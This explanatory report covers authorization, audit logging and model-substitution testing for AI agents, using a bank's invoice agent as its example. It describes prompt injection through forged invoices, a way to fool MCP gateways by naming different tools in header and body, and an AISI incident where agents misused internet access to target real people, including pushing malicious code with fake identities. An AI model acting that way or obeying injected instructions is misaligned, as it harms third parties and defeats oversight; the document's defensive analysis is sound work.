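Rich authorization requests, an IETF standard from 2023, let the caller send a structured description of the access it wants, with more detail than named scopes allow. A payment request can specify the amount, the currency and the recipient's account. The bank's authorisation server could then issue a token for drafting a payment of €1,250 to one account, and an agent that had read a forged notice could not use that token to pay a different account. This suits the riskiest step in the invoice agent's work better than any other extension here. But the payment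 system has to define those fields and check each request against them, and the approved details must come from somewhere other than the agent's reading of the invoice. Open banking services use this approach, while mail services have mostly kept to plain scopes.

Short-lived tokens limit how long access lasts. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) defines *just-in-time* access as granting rights when a task needs them and removing them when the task ends. For the bank, this could mean a ten-minute token for each batch of invoices. Ten minutes is still long enough for software to copy a mailbox, and a refresh token kept beside the access token undoes much of the protection because it can be used to obtain new access tokens.

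Other proposals would give the target system more information about a request. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) describes tokens that carry the identities of the user and the software, along with the authorisation context, through a chain of services in one trusted domain. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) adds a field that identifies the acting agent. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining* (Schwenkschuster, 2026) covers chains that cross between organisations, but it was still a draft in July, two months after the IETF closed its last call for comments (IETF, 2026). With these, the bank's payment system could trace a request to a particular clerk acting through the invoice agent, but it would still need a rule that uses this information.

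### The Model Context Protocol's rules

Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol through which agents find and call tools. The connector is an MCP server, and the agent's software is its client. The current rules, in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), apply OAuth to the connection between them.

Under these rules, the client must state which server it wants a token for, and the server must reject any token issued for another service. A token for the bank's file store therefore can't open its expenses system. The server also must not pass the client's token to another system. If an MCP server needs to fetch messages from the mail service, it must obtain a separate token.

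The rules also cover agents that request too little access. Suppose the invoice agent has a token for reading purchase orders and tries to draft a payment. The server should refuse and name the scope that the action requires. The client can then request a new token with that scope, and should include the scopes it requested earlier so that it doesn't lose access mid-task. An agent that starts with narrow access can therefore keep gaining more, unless the authorisation server or a person refuses. A client acting on its own behalf may instead stop after the first refusal, which seems the better choice for an agent running overnight.

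If the server doesn't name a scope at the start, the client should request every scope on the server's published list. The protocol's designers intend this list to contain only the scopes needed for basic use, but if a developer lists every scope the server supports, agents will request them all.

All of this is optional, because the published text of the July 2026 revision lets MCP developers have no authorisation at all. Authorisation servers that take part must implement OAuth 2.1, which is still a draft. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026), which summarises a report by the security company Akamai, overstates this requirement by saying that the revision mandates OAuth 2.1.

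Older servers may also follow older rules. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) counts five stages in the protocol's approach to authentication since 2024. *Agent authorization, on the record* (Brennenstuhl) compares 39 public servers with 23 requirements of the July revision. By early November 2026, the project had observations for 611 of the 897 server-requirement pairs. Its scanner reads only the metadata that servers publish, so it can't show whether a server rejects another service's token. A customer can test this on its own connectors by creating two trial accounts and presenting one server's token to the other.

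### Access through the customer's identity provider

Under MCP's usual arrangement, each employee connects to each server separately and approves its permissions. Agentic AI Foundation's *Implementing enterprise-managed MCP authorization in Keycloak* warns that this encourages employees to approve permissions blindly. The arrangement also leaves the security team with no single place to set a policy.

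Cross-application access moves the access decision to the customer's identity provider. *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) describes MCP's version, which became stable in June 2026. An administrator approves a server once for the organisation. When an employee signs in, the agent's client gets a signed statement from the identity provider and exchanges it for an access token at the target system's authorisation server. The identity provider can refuse to issue the statement based on the employee's group, role or circumstances. Employees don't choose an account during this process, so they are less likely to connect a personal one by mistake.

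Okta was the first identity provider to support it. Anthropic added it to Claude, and Microsoft added it to Visual Studio Code, its code editor. At launch, seven companies' servers accepted it, including those of Asana, Atlassian and Figma. A bank that wants to run its own identity provider could use Keycloak, which is open source. These products arrived before the standard. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), the underlying proposal, was still an IETF draft as of its May revision.

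The bank can approve or refuse connections in one place, but it gets no finer scopes. It can use its identity provider to let only the accounts department connect Claude to Atlassian, but Atlassian decides which permissions exist. An employee must also sign in to start the process, so it does little for an invoice agent that runs unattended.

The table lists the main mechanisms and who has to support each one.

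| Mechanism | Status in late 2026 | What it can narrow | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth token exchange | Published IETF standard; available in products | Audience and scopes at a hand-over | Authorisation server issuing a narrower token |
| Rich authorization requests | Published IETF standard; used mainly for payments and open banking | A single action, down to amount and recipient | Target system defining and enforcing the details |
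| MCP authorisation rules | Published protocol; support varies between servers | The server that will accept a token, and its scopes | Server developer following optional rules |
| Cross-application access | IETF draft; already in products | Which employees can connect to which systems | Identity provider, agent's client and target system |
| Transaction tokens | IETF draft | Supplies context for decisions inside one domain | Every service in the chain |
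| Identity chaining | IETF draft as of July | Preserves identity and authorisation between domains | Authorisation servers in both domains |

### Why the stolen Drift tokens worked

In August 2025, thieves used valid tokens to copy data from hundreds of organisations. The tokens belonged to Drift, a sales chat agent owned by the software company Salesloft. Customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept sales records and support cases.

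The security firm Mandiant, which investigated for Salesloft, found that the thieves had been inside Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June. From there they reached Drift's cloud environment and took the OAuth tokens it held for customers. Google's threat researchers reported that the thieves used the tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August to export Salesforce data, then searched it for passwords and cloud access keys. Google said more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. The thieves also used Drift tokens to read email in a small number of Google Workspace accounts.

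The stolen tokens worked because a target system accepts a bearer token from anyone who presents it. Salesforce received requests that appeared to come from an application its customers had approved, within the permissions they had granted. Multi-factor authentication did not stop the thieves because they never had to sign in as a person. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August, after the thieves had taken the data.

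Some of the mechanisms above would not have helped much. An audience check doesn't stop a thief from using a stolen Salesforce token at Salesforce, and short-lived access tokens don't stop a thief who also has the refresh token. Narrower permissions would have reduced the loss, because a chat agent that books sales meetings has little need for the full text of old support cases.

Okta reported that an attempt to use a stolen Drift token on its Salesforce account failed because Okta had set Salesforce to accept connections only from approved IP addresses. The bank could set the same restriction on any system the agent uses, if that system allows it and the agent's vendor connects from a stable set of addresses. The restriction wouldn't stop thieves who sent their requests from the vendor's own machines.

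### Limits the bank can impose alone

The bank doesn't need the vendor's help to create accounts with narrow permissions on its own systems. In the purchasing system, it could build a view that contains only open purchase orders and let the agent's account read nothing else. In the payment system, it could limit the account to creating drafts. The same limits would apply to anyone who stole the account's credentials. However, everything the account can reach remains exposed, so an agent acting on a malicious instruction could still copy every open order.

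The bank can also put a gateway between the agent and its target systems. This software examines each request and decides whether to pass it on. It can also hold the credentials for the target systems, so the vendor's platform never has them. *Whose Authority Reaches the Tools?* (Stevens, 2026) describes an agent that can only propose emails. After an employee approves one, the company's own backend obtains a token for that employee and sends the message. The agent never holds a mail token, so injected instructions can't make it use one.

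This moves the risk to the backend. Stevens notes that anyone who controls the backend can act as recently active employees on the company's servers. A gateway also protects only the traffic that passes through it. If the vendor's connector can still reach the mailbox directly with another token, the bank has to remove that direct permission or make the mailbox accept requests only from the gateway.

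MCP has made gateways simpler to build. *The 2026-07-28 Specification* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) explains that each request over the web now carries the name of its tool in a header, which a gateway can read without opening the rest of the message. But SC Media's summary of Akamai's report warns that an attacker may be able to name one tool in the header and another in the body. A gateway that checks only the header could see "look up purchase order" and let through a request to draft a payment. It should reject any request where the two names differ. It also has to read the body to check an amount or an account number.

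Some experimental evidence supports this kind of enforcement. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) simulated a federation of eight organisations and tested 14 kinds of attack against agents running on five models. Their proxy checked who was calling, what software the caller was running, and whether each tool call involved writes to other organisations, repeated transactions or bulk reads. With every check on, the share of attacks contained rose from 43% to 84%. The checks took about 174 microseconds per request, which is too short a delay to justify leaving them out.

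A bank acting alone shouldn't expect the same improvement, because part of it came from checking the caller's model, tools and system prompt. In a real deployment, the agent's operator would have to supply signed reports of these. Those checks also don't stop instructions hidden in the data an agent reads, which is the invoice agent's main danger. Other AI models judged the outcomes. Even with all the checks, about one attack in six succeeded.

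Transaction limits cap the damage when other controls fail. Suppose the payment system rejects any draft that exceeds €10,000 or would take the night's total above €50,000. An agent misled by a forged notice could still draft five payments of €9,900 to the wrong account, for a total of €49,500. A limit on new recipients would catch this sooner. For example, the system could block drafts to an account until an employee has confirmed it by telephone. The bank can also cap how many messages or orders the agent can fetch in an hour. If the caps are too low, the agent will stall at the end of the month, when many invoices arrive together.

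Finally, the bank can revoke access by withdrawing consent, cancelling refresh tokens or disabling the agent's account. An access token can keep working until it expires, often for about an hour, because many target systems check its signature and expiry time without checking with the issuer whether it has been cancelled. Disabling the account in the target system can be faster. The bank should time both with a trial account. Revocation can't retrieve data that has already been taken, and somebody has to notice the problem first, by which time an attacker may have had days of access, as the thieves who used Drift's tokens did for at least ten days.

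### Harm within the permitted scope

An agent can do harm without exceeding any technical limit. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found an example in July 2026 in cybersecurity challenges its staff had run. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs across seven models. In 10 runs, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

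None of the agents broke out of its sandbox. They used internet access that AISI had given them for downloading tools, but they used it for other purposes. The evaluators had also turned off the developers' filters against misuse, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task by the intended route. These conditions are very different from those of a routine task such as processing invoices, and AISI says it can't tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. But some agents behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompts don't explain every case. Customers therefore have good reason not to grant an agent broad access and trust it to use only what its task requires.

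AISI paused its riskiest evaluations and changed its controls. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes live monitoring of evaluations and tighter limits on internet access. Where the platform permits it, a customer can likewise limit its agent's code to contacting only the addresses it needs.

Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, argues that AISI's agents had capabilities broader than their intended authority. He proposes that a system check each action against the task and the chain of people and software that authorised it. The aim is sensible, but an access token doesn't describe a task, and software can enforce only the parts of a task that someone has written in a form it can check. The excessive commissions that Acciarri and Sullivan described passed every platform's permission checks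 because none compared the commission with the margin on the deal.

Invoices are easier to check than most work because the bank already has a record of what it agreed to buy. Its payment system can reject a draft that has no matching purchase order or exceeds the order's amount, as well as a second payment against the same order. But a valid invoice for goods that never arrived will pass all these checks unless the system also has a record of the delivery.

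## What do the logs show, and can they be trusted?

Suppose an auditor finds in June that a payment the bank's agent drafted in November went to a fraudster's account. To reconstruct what happened, the bank needs six records:

- the request that started the run, such as a schedule, a new email or a clerk's question
- the data the agent retrieved, including the invoice and the purchase order
- the reasoning the model gave before it acted
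- the tool call that created the draft, with the amount and the account number
- the credential the connector used
- the resulting change in the payment system

The bank runs the payment system, so it has its own record of the change there, and the invoice may still be in the mailbox. For most other evidence, the bank depends on what the vendor recorded and lets customers export.

### What the vendors export

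The table compares three exports: OpenAI's logs for workspace agents, Anthropic's transcripts for Cowork (its agent for office tasks), and Microsoft's audit records for Copilot and for agents built in Copilot Studio. The Cowork entries come from Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ* and cover sessions that run in Anthropic's cloud, such as overnight tasks.

| | OpenAI workspace agents | Anthropic's Cowork | Microsoft Copilot |
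|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Events for runs and triggers | Text of the prompt | Message ID without the text |
| Data retrieved | Events for connector calls | Text that tools returned | ID, name and sensitivity label of each file or email |
| Model's reasoning | Not among the listed events | Left out | Not among the listed fields |
| Tool call | Start and completion of each connector call | Inputs and results, shortened by default | Action on each item, such as read or modify |
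| Credential | Event for resolving the connector's OAuth credential | User or agent ID, but no connector settings | User ID and agent ID |
| Effect on target system | Completion of the call | Result the tool returned | Success or failure |
| Who can export it | Enterprise and Edu workspaces | Claude Enterprise customers | Organisations with auditing turned on |
| How long it lasts | Depends on plan and workspace settings | No default limit | 180 days by default |
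| Price | Comes with those plans | Comes with that plan | Included; longer retention costs more |

Even the fullest of these can omit the most important item. Cowork transcripts include text that the agent reads through its tools but leave out PDFs and images. If the model read the forged invoice as a PDF, the bank would need the original email to see the invoice's contents. Microsoft's record has a useful field for this case that shows whether Microsoft detected a prompt injection in a file or email, but it can't flag an attack that Microsoft's filter missed.

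Microsoft's default retention period for the November record would have ended by June. According to *Control 1.7*, a third-party guide to Microsoft's audit settings, keeping Copilot records longer requires a licence such as Microsoft 365 E5, and keeping them for up to ten years requires an extra licence for each user. Microsoft keeps records from other companies' AI applications for 180 days and charges by the number of records.

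Cowork's cloud transcripts don't expire, but Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* explains that, by default, users control how long they last. Anthropic can't return a transcript after a user deletes it. The bank should therefore copy each one soon after the run ends.

Some customers get much less. According to OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation*, the export is available only to Enterprise and Edu workspaces, so a company on the Business plan can run workspace agents but cannot get the export. Anthropic keeps a separate activity feed for six years, which records who did what and when but not the text of prompts or responses. A bank whose own harness calls Claude with an API key cannot get that text through Anthropic's compliance service and has to record it itself. Anthropic also excludes sessions on employees' computers if zero data retention applies to them, so the customer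 has to keep its own records of those sessions.

Recording also has to be on before the incident. Anthropic's feed starts when a customer first enables it, and in some accounts an administrator can later switch it off. The feed records who switched it off, but nobody can recover the activity it missed.

### What Ansari found across four vendors

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares vendors' documentation with twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and controlling AI systems. It focuses on what regulators could require, but much of it also applies to customers. It uses copies, dated 22 May 2026, of documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, and covers Amazon in less detail.

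Ansari gave each mechanism one of four ratings, from "speculative" to "currently deployable". Fifteen of the twenty received the top rating, which means at least one major provider has the underlying technology in commercial use. A mechanism with that rating may still be incomplete or easy to evade.

A second person independently rated seven of the mechanisms and agreed with Ansari on five. The weighted agreement score was 0.74, which researchers usually call substantial, though the unweighted score was 0.53. They disagreed on signed tool calls and visible reasoning, both of which matter for reconstructing a payment, and the second rater was one step more cautious on each.

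Ansari also assumed in these ratings that whoever operates the platform follows its documented procedures and reports honestly. A bank checking its vendor's logs can't assume this. When Ansari instead considered a state running its own platform, none of the twenty mechanisms was adequate. A commercial vendor is far less likely to deceive its customers than a hostile state, but it has similar control over the records its platform produces.

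Account logs are among the top-rated mechanisms. All four vendors tie requests to an identified customer account and offer some logs, apart from the records they keep to detect misuse. Amazon uses CloudTrail, its general activity log. Google always records administrative changes, but customers must separately enable its logs of data access. For other companies' models on its platform, Google can also write each request and response to a database table that the customer owns, but only if the customer uses a regional endpoint (an address tied to one region).

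### Reasoning, raw and summarised

A bank that calls a model from its own software may be able to record some of the reasoning that the exports leave out. According to Ansari, in the May documentation Anthropic offered developers a choice of raw reasoning, a summary, or only a signature. OpenAI provided summaries and withheld the raw reasoning as a safety measure. Google displayed the full reasoning in its console but gave programs only a signature.

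A summary of the model's reasoning may omit the sentence an investigator needs, such as the one in which the model accepted the new account number. The raw reasoning gives more detail, but Ansari cites research showing that models sometimes write reasoning that doesn't reflect how they reached an answer. The bank can use the raw reasoning to find leads, such as a mention of the forged notice, and then check the mailbox for that notice. It shouldn't treat the reasoning as proof of why the agent acted.

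### Why the vendor's signature doesn't settle a dispute

Anthropic and Google attach cryptographic signatures to their models' reasoning. An agent's harness sends earlier reasoning back to the model at the next step, and the vendor's system checks the signature to confirm that the model wrote that reasoning. Google also signs tool calls, and Gemini 3 Pro rejects requests that lack a required signature. Ansari found no equivalent signing at OpenAI or Amazon.

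These signatures protect the vendor from altered text, but they are much less useful in a dispute about the vendor's own record. Suppose the bank gives its auditor a signed passage of model output containing the claim that the supplier confirmed the new account. The auditor cannot check the signature and must ask the vendor, whose answer is no better evidence than its other statements. The vendor also controls the signing system, so it could produce a valid signature for different text.

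Ansari recognises that the signatures are not "third-party-verifiable provenance", but rates them adequate against deployers with low or medium capabilities, because such deployers cannot forge them. That is reasonable when the deployer is another company using the vendor's model, but it doesn't help a bank that wants to know whether the vendor's record is accurate.

A public-key signature would be better evidence. The vendor would sign each record with a private key and publish a matching key that anyone could use to check the signature. Once the bank had a copy of a signed record, the vendor could not alter the record unnoticed or plausibly deny having issued it. The vendor could still sign a false record or omit a record entirely.

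The bank can get some of this protection without relying on the vendor. Anthropic advises customers to store a hash of each exported record, a short value that changes if anyone edits the text. If the bank also deposits the hashes with an independent timestamping service, an auditor can confirm that nobody has changed the records since then. The hashes would not reveal edits made before the export. OpenAI's log files have the same limitation. The company describes them as immutable, but the customer has to rely on OpenAI for that until it downloads them.

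Better monitoring software doesn't solve the problem either. *Auditable Agents* (2026) compared tools for observing agents and found that they do nothing to establish who was responsible or protect the integrity of the evidence. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out that ordinary audit logs have a basic weakness because the party whose behaviour is in question writes, stores and displays them.

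### Whose name appears on the action

An investigator can blame the wrong person even when the log is accurate. In *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, published by the security company Red Canary, Graeber examines a May 2026 test in which an agent acting for an employee sent an email with the subject "Here is your invoice" to an outside address. Exchange recorded the employee as the user and put the agent's ID in a separate field, so someone who read only the user field would have blamed the employee.

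Graeber needed three logs to find out what had happened. The Exchange entry contained an IP address that belonged to Microsoft. Graeber used the token's ID to find the matching entry in the log of calls to Microsoft Graph, which contained the real address. The sign-in log contained the agent's name and the scopes in its token. Microsoft has no field that records that an agent acted on behalf of a user, so Graeber inferred it from two values, one identifying the caller as an agent and the other identifying the account it acted for as a person's. The email's settings also kept it out of the employee's Sent Items folder, where the employee might have noticed it.

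Microsoft's audit log records agents under existing account types, with an agent identity appearing as an application's account and an agent user as a user. Microsoft tells administrators to check the agentType field to distinguish them, but its *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic* warns that customers' existing alerts don't recognise the new values. A program that reads the audit log through Graph must also send a special header to receive the value for agent users. The bank should check that its monitoring does this, or it could mistake the agent's account for an employee's.

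These fields help only if the agent has its own identity. *Five Primitives* points out that when an agent signs in with an employee's password or key, no downstream log can distinguish the agent from the employee.

Shared accounts can hide which employee made a request. OpenAI's workspace agents generally use a shared connection or the builder's own when employees call them from Slack, because Slack can't pause the run while each employee signs in. If several clerks use the invoice agent this way, the purchasing system records the same account for all of them. The bank then has to search OpenAI's record of the run to find out which clerk made the request.

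Few organisations seem able to consistently trace an agent's actions to a human sponsor. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which 28% of organisations said they could do so in all their environments.

### Where a platform's log ends

Tracing becomes harder when the agent's work crosses several systems. Suppose two clerks ask the agent about the same supplier at almost the same time. The agent makes five searches in the purchasing system, retries one and passes another to a helper agent on a different platform. The purchasing system correctly logs every search under the agent's account, but its log doesn't show which clerk's request led to which search.

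More detailed logs of the same kind may not help. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proves that audit logs and causal traces cannot, in general, show which actions belong to the same delegation (a user's grant of authority to an agent). A causal trace records which piece of software called which, but it may not show whose authority the agent was using, for example when one running agent serves two clerks. Investigators often match events by time instead, but this is guesswork when requests overlap.

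The bank could sort the searches without guessing if each delegation had its own identifier and every system recorded it. The proposed transaction tokens could carry such an identifier within one company's systems, but in a chain that crosses several vendors, each vendor would have to preserve it. *Authorization Architectures* notes that agents in the middle of a chain may discard or summarise the task that a person approved. The bank is also limited by the shortest retention period. If one platform keeps its records for six years and another for 180 days, the bank can reconstruct the full chain for only 180 days.

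The bank has even less evidence if the forged notice came from somebody else's agent. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to trace such an agent. An authorised investigator puts distinctive text where the agent will read it, then asks the model's vendor to search the session logs from around that time. The method reliably identified sessions in tests involving messages, websites and cyberattacks. But only the vendor can run the search, so a victim needs its cooperation.

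### Two documented gaps

In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes returned information from a file without properly recording the access in the audit log. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* describes this as a way to read files undetected. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) explains more precisely that Copilot could use a file's contents while the audit event left out the file's name. An investigator might therefore have seen that an employee used Copilot, but not that Copilot had opened a salary spreadsheet, for example.

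Microsoft fixed the flaw in August. According to Neowin's *Microsoft Copilot's quiet flaw exposes audit log failures*, Korman published his findings because Microsoft said it would not tell customers. If a log entry from before the fix doesn't name a file, a customer relying on it in an investigation can't conclude that Copilot didn't access the file. Customers could not have detected the flaw from the log, because the entries looked normal.

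In 2026, Anthropic's logging had a gap because it did not cover Cowork, not because of a fault. Claude for Operators' *Audit & Compliance*, a third-party guide last checked in February, warned that Anthropic's audit logs, compliance service and data exports did not capture Cowork sessions. Anthropic has since added Cowork sessions, and its *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* acknowledges that this "closes a gap".

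Anthropic's export omits cloud sessions of Claude Code, its programming agent. For sessions on an employee's computer, the transcript covers what Claude received and returned, but not everything that happened on the machine. If Claude wrote a script that deleted files, for example, the transcript might include the script but not the deletions. A customer should ask which products and modes the log covers before employees start using them, because Anthropic can't later supply records of activity it didn't log.

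### Comparing the vendor's log with the target system's

The bank's best independent check is to compare the vendor's log with the logs of its own systems. For one night's work, it would list every tool call in the vendor's export and every request the purchasing and payment systems received from the agent's account. It would then match the two lists by request or token ID where both logs have one, and otherwise by time, amount and supplier.

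Before using the logs, the bank has to remove duplicates, because OpenAI and Anthropic both warn that they may deliver an event more than once. It also has to wait for late entries. OpenAI aims for 99% of events to reach a log file within 30 minutes, and Anthropic recommends that customers request overlapping time periods to catch events indexed late. Anthropic's lists come without a total count or a checksum, so the bank can't confirm from the export alone that it has every event.

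Suppose the payment system received 41 drafts, but the vendor's log contains only 40 calls to create drafts. The extra draft could mean that the log is incomplete, or that somebody used the agent's credential outside the platform. A thief using a stolen token, as in the Drift case, would leave this kind of mismatch. A call in the log with no matching draft could mean that the payment system refused it, or that a connector reported success when nothing had happened. The bank should investigate both kinds of mismatch, and it can automate the comparison for drafts, since there are few of them and each one matters.

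Reads are harder to compare because many systems don't log each one, or do so only if an administrator turns the logging on. The bank can test whether reads are logged by putting an unusual phrase in a fake emailed invoice and asking the agent about the invoice. The mailbox log should show that the agent opened the email, and the vendor's transcript should contain the phrase. This test can reveal a missing category of records, but it probably wouldn't have caught the Copilot flaw unless the tester happened to ask in a way that triggered it.

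The comparison is less independent when one company runs both systems. If a Microsoft agent reads a Microsoft mailbox, Microsoft writes both logs, as it wrote all three in Graeber's example. Logs from separate Microsoft services can still expose an ordinary software fault, because the same fault may not affect both. They are little protection against a false account from Microsoft. A payment system the bank runs, or a gateway on the bank's own machines, provides a record that the agent's vendor can't edit.

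The comparison also can't show what the vendor does with an invoice after the agent fetches it. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes a record that eligible customers can get each time Anthropic staff view their stored data, but Anthropic's own tools produce that record. Hardware-backed logs could provide stronger evidence of what software ran.

Matching logs also don't show that an action was right. In the November fraud, both logs would contain the same amount and the same wrong account number, so the bank would still need to check that number against the supplier's account on record.

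## Can a customer tell which model is answering?

Suppose the bank spent weeks comparing models before choosing one for its invoice agent. The contract, every request from the bank's software, and every response name that model. None of this proves which model answered, because the vendor's software fills in the name on the response and could fill in the same name whichever model wrote the text.

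Asking a model to identify itself is also unreliable. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked several open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, to identify themselves. At best, the models gave their family and developer, and they answered questions about their size or compression correctly less than 5% of the time. When the researchers added a system prompt introducing the model as Meta's Llama, other companies' models generally identified themselves as Llama.

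The choice of model can also change how long a vendor keeps customer data. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company keeps prompts and responses for its Fable models for at least 30 days by default. Zero data retention on older models doesn't automatically carry over to these, though some customers can get a temporary exemption.

### Changes the vendor discloses

Some model names, such as those ending in "latest", switch to a new version whenever the vendor releases one. Even when a customer specifies a precise name, a different model can answer. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model twice its size. Together AI announced this in its public changelog, but a customer who didn't read the changelog could easily have missed it.

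Separate automated checks called safety classifiers examine each request to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, launched in June 2026, and can divert the request to a less capable model. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) reported at launch that flagged queries on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry went to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions.

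The rules have since changed. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, which also covers Fable 5.1 and 5.2, says that only requests about offensive cybersecurity techniques now go to Opus 4.8, while flagged requests about biology, chemistry and the development of frontier language models go to Opus 5. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning get no fallback. In Claude's apps, including Cowork, switching is on by default. The user sees a notice when the model switches, and the conversation stays on Opus until the user changes it back.

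When a safety classifier blocks a request to Fable through Anthropic's API, the customer gets a refusal unless they have turned on fallback, which sends the request to another model. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that customers can accept the company's recommended routing, which it doesn't publish for each model, or choose up to three permitted models themselves. Nothing else triggers fallback, so if the requested model is overloaded, the customer gets an error. A bank that wants fallback should name a model it has tested, so that an untested one never drafts a payment.

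The bank's software also has to read the right part of the response. If a response arrives in pieces and the model switches midway, the opening message still names Fable, and only later parts name the model that finished. For about an hour after the switch, Anthropic may send the rest of the conversation straight to the fallback model. Those responses name the model that answered, but they have no marker for a new switch.

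The classifiers also check files and content from connectors. An invoice from a toxicology laboratory could conceivably trigger a refusal or a switch to another model, even if nobody at the bank had asked about biology. Anthropic runs similar checks on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

### Changes nobody announces

The model's name stays the same when a change is undisclosed. A provider might send some requests to a cheaper model, or it might quantize the model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits. Quantization saves memory and computing time but slightly alters the answers. The change might also be an accidental fault.

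In August and September 2025, three infrastructure faults degraded Claude's answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes a routing error that affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, a server misconfiguration that corrupted output, and a compiler bug that affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. One fault affected some Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August to 4 September, according to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025). The company said detailed user reports helped it isolate the faults. It also said it never intentionally lowers quality because of demand, but customers have to take this on trust.

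Evidence of substitution is stronger among unofficial resellers, which sell access to closed models without documenting where they get it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested 24 endpoints from three such resellers, each endpoint offering one model. Eleven failed a fingerprint check against the official service. On one set of medical questions, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84%, while the resellers' versions scored about 37%. The researchers caution that a fingerprint match with another model supports substitution but doesn't prove it. A bank that buys directly from the developer avoids the reseller's incentive to cheat, but faults like Anthropic's could still affect it.

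### Comparing answers with a reference

A tester can use statistics to look for undisclosed changes to a model. The tester sends a fixed set of prompts, usually several times each because a model can answer the same prompt differently, and compares the answers with those from a trusted reference copy of the model. If the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain, the tester rejects the claim that the models are the same.

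Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed an early version of this test. They used 25 short passages from Wikipedia and collected about ten continuations of each from both sides, up to 50 tokens (words or parts of words) long. To score how similar two continuations were, they counted the positions where both had the same token. They then calculated:

**Distance** = average similarity within the reference + average similarity within the tested service − 2 × average similarity between the two

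If both sides run the same model, the distance should be close to zero. To decide how large is too large, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two sides many times and recalculate the distance each time. The tester rejects the hypothesis that the models are the same if the original distance exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, which keeps false alarms to about 5%.

In simulations, this test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked models. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints serving Llama models in summer 2024 and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than $1.

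The following year, Cai and colleagues showed that a provider could easily defeat the test. When only 20% of the answers came from a compressed model, the test did no better than chance. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's style were right only about half the time when distinguishing a compressed model from the original. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

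Honest providers also complicate testing, because they choose their own settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) adjusts for temperature across the whole batch of responses, then calculates how improbable each response is under the claimed model. An honest provider's settings tend to shift all the responses together, but a substitute model produces individual responses that are still improbable after the adjustment, and the test counts these.

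Other recent tests work without the model's weights. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, ask for obscure numerical facts that the claimed model always answers the same way, even if wrongly, and count how often the tested service answers differently. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asks for one-word answers, such as a random number between 1 and 100, because each model favours different answers. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) also uses biases in supposedly random answers, and estimates the share of requests that go to another model.

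| Test | Reference it needs | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Samples from a trusted copy | Median of 77.4% for compressed or watermarked models | About 5% by design |
| Mei and colleagues | The model's weights | At least 69% in 13 of 16 settings, with 10% substitution and 200 requests | At most 6.9% on any ordinary endpoint |
| Fang and colleagues | The official service | 155 of 155 full substitutions | 0 of 16 |
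| Bruckner | A trusted service | About 89% with roughly 120 one-word answers | About 11% |
| *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* | Earlier responses from the claimed model | 85% on average, with 30% substitution | 1.7% |

Full substitution is much easier to detect than partial substitution. In simulations, Fang and colleagues' test detected partial substitution 95% of the time only when at least 15% to 34% of requests went to a budget model, or at least 22% to 55% went to a model of the same class. Once they had the reference answers, auditing even OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67.

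Each team also tends to find its own method works best. When Fang and colleagues ran the method from *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* on 16 genuine endpoints, it raised four false alarms. Mei and colleagues found that Gao's test never detected a 10% substitution once it was recalibrated to allow for honest providers' settings. A customer should therefore try any such test on a service it knows to be genuine before using it to accuse a supplier.

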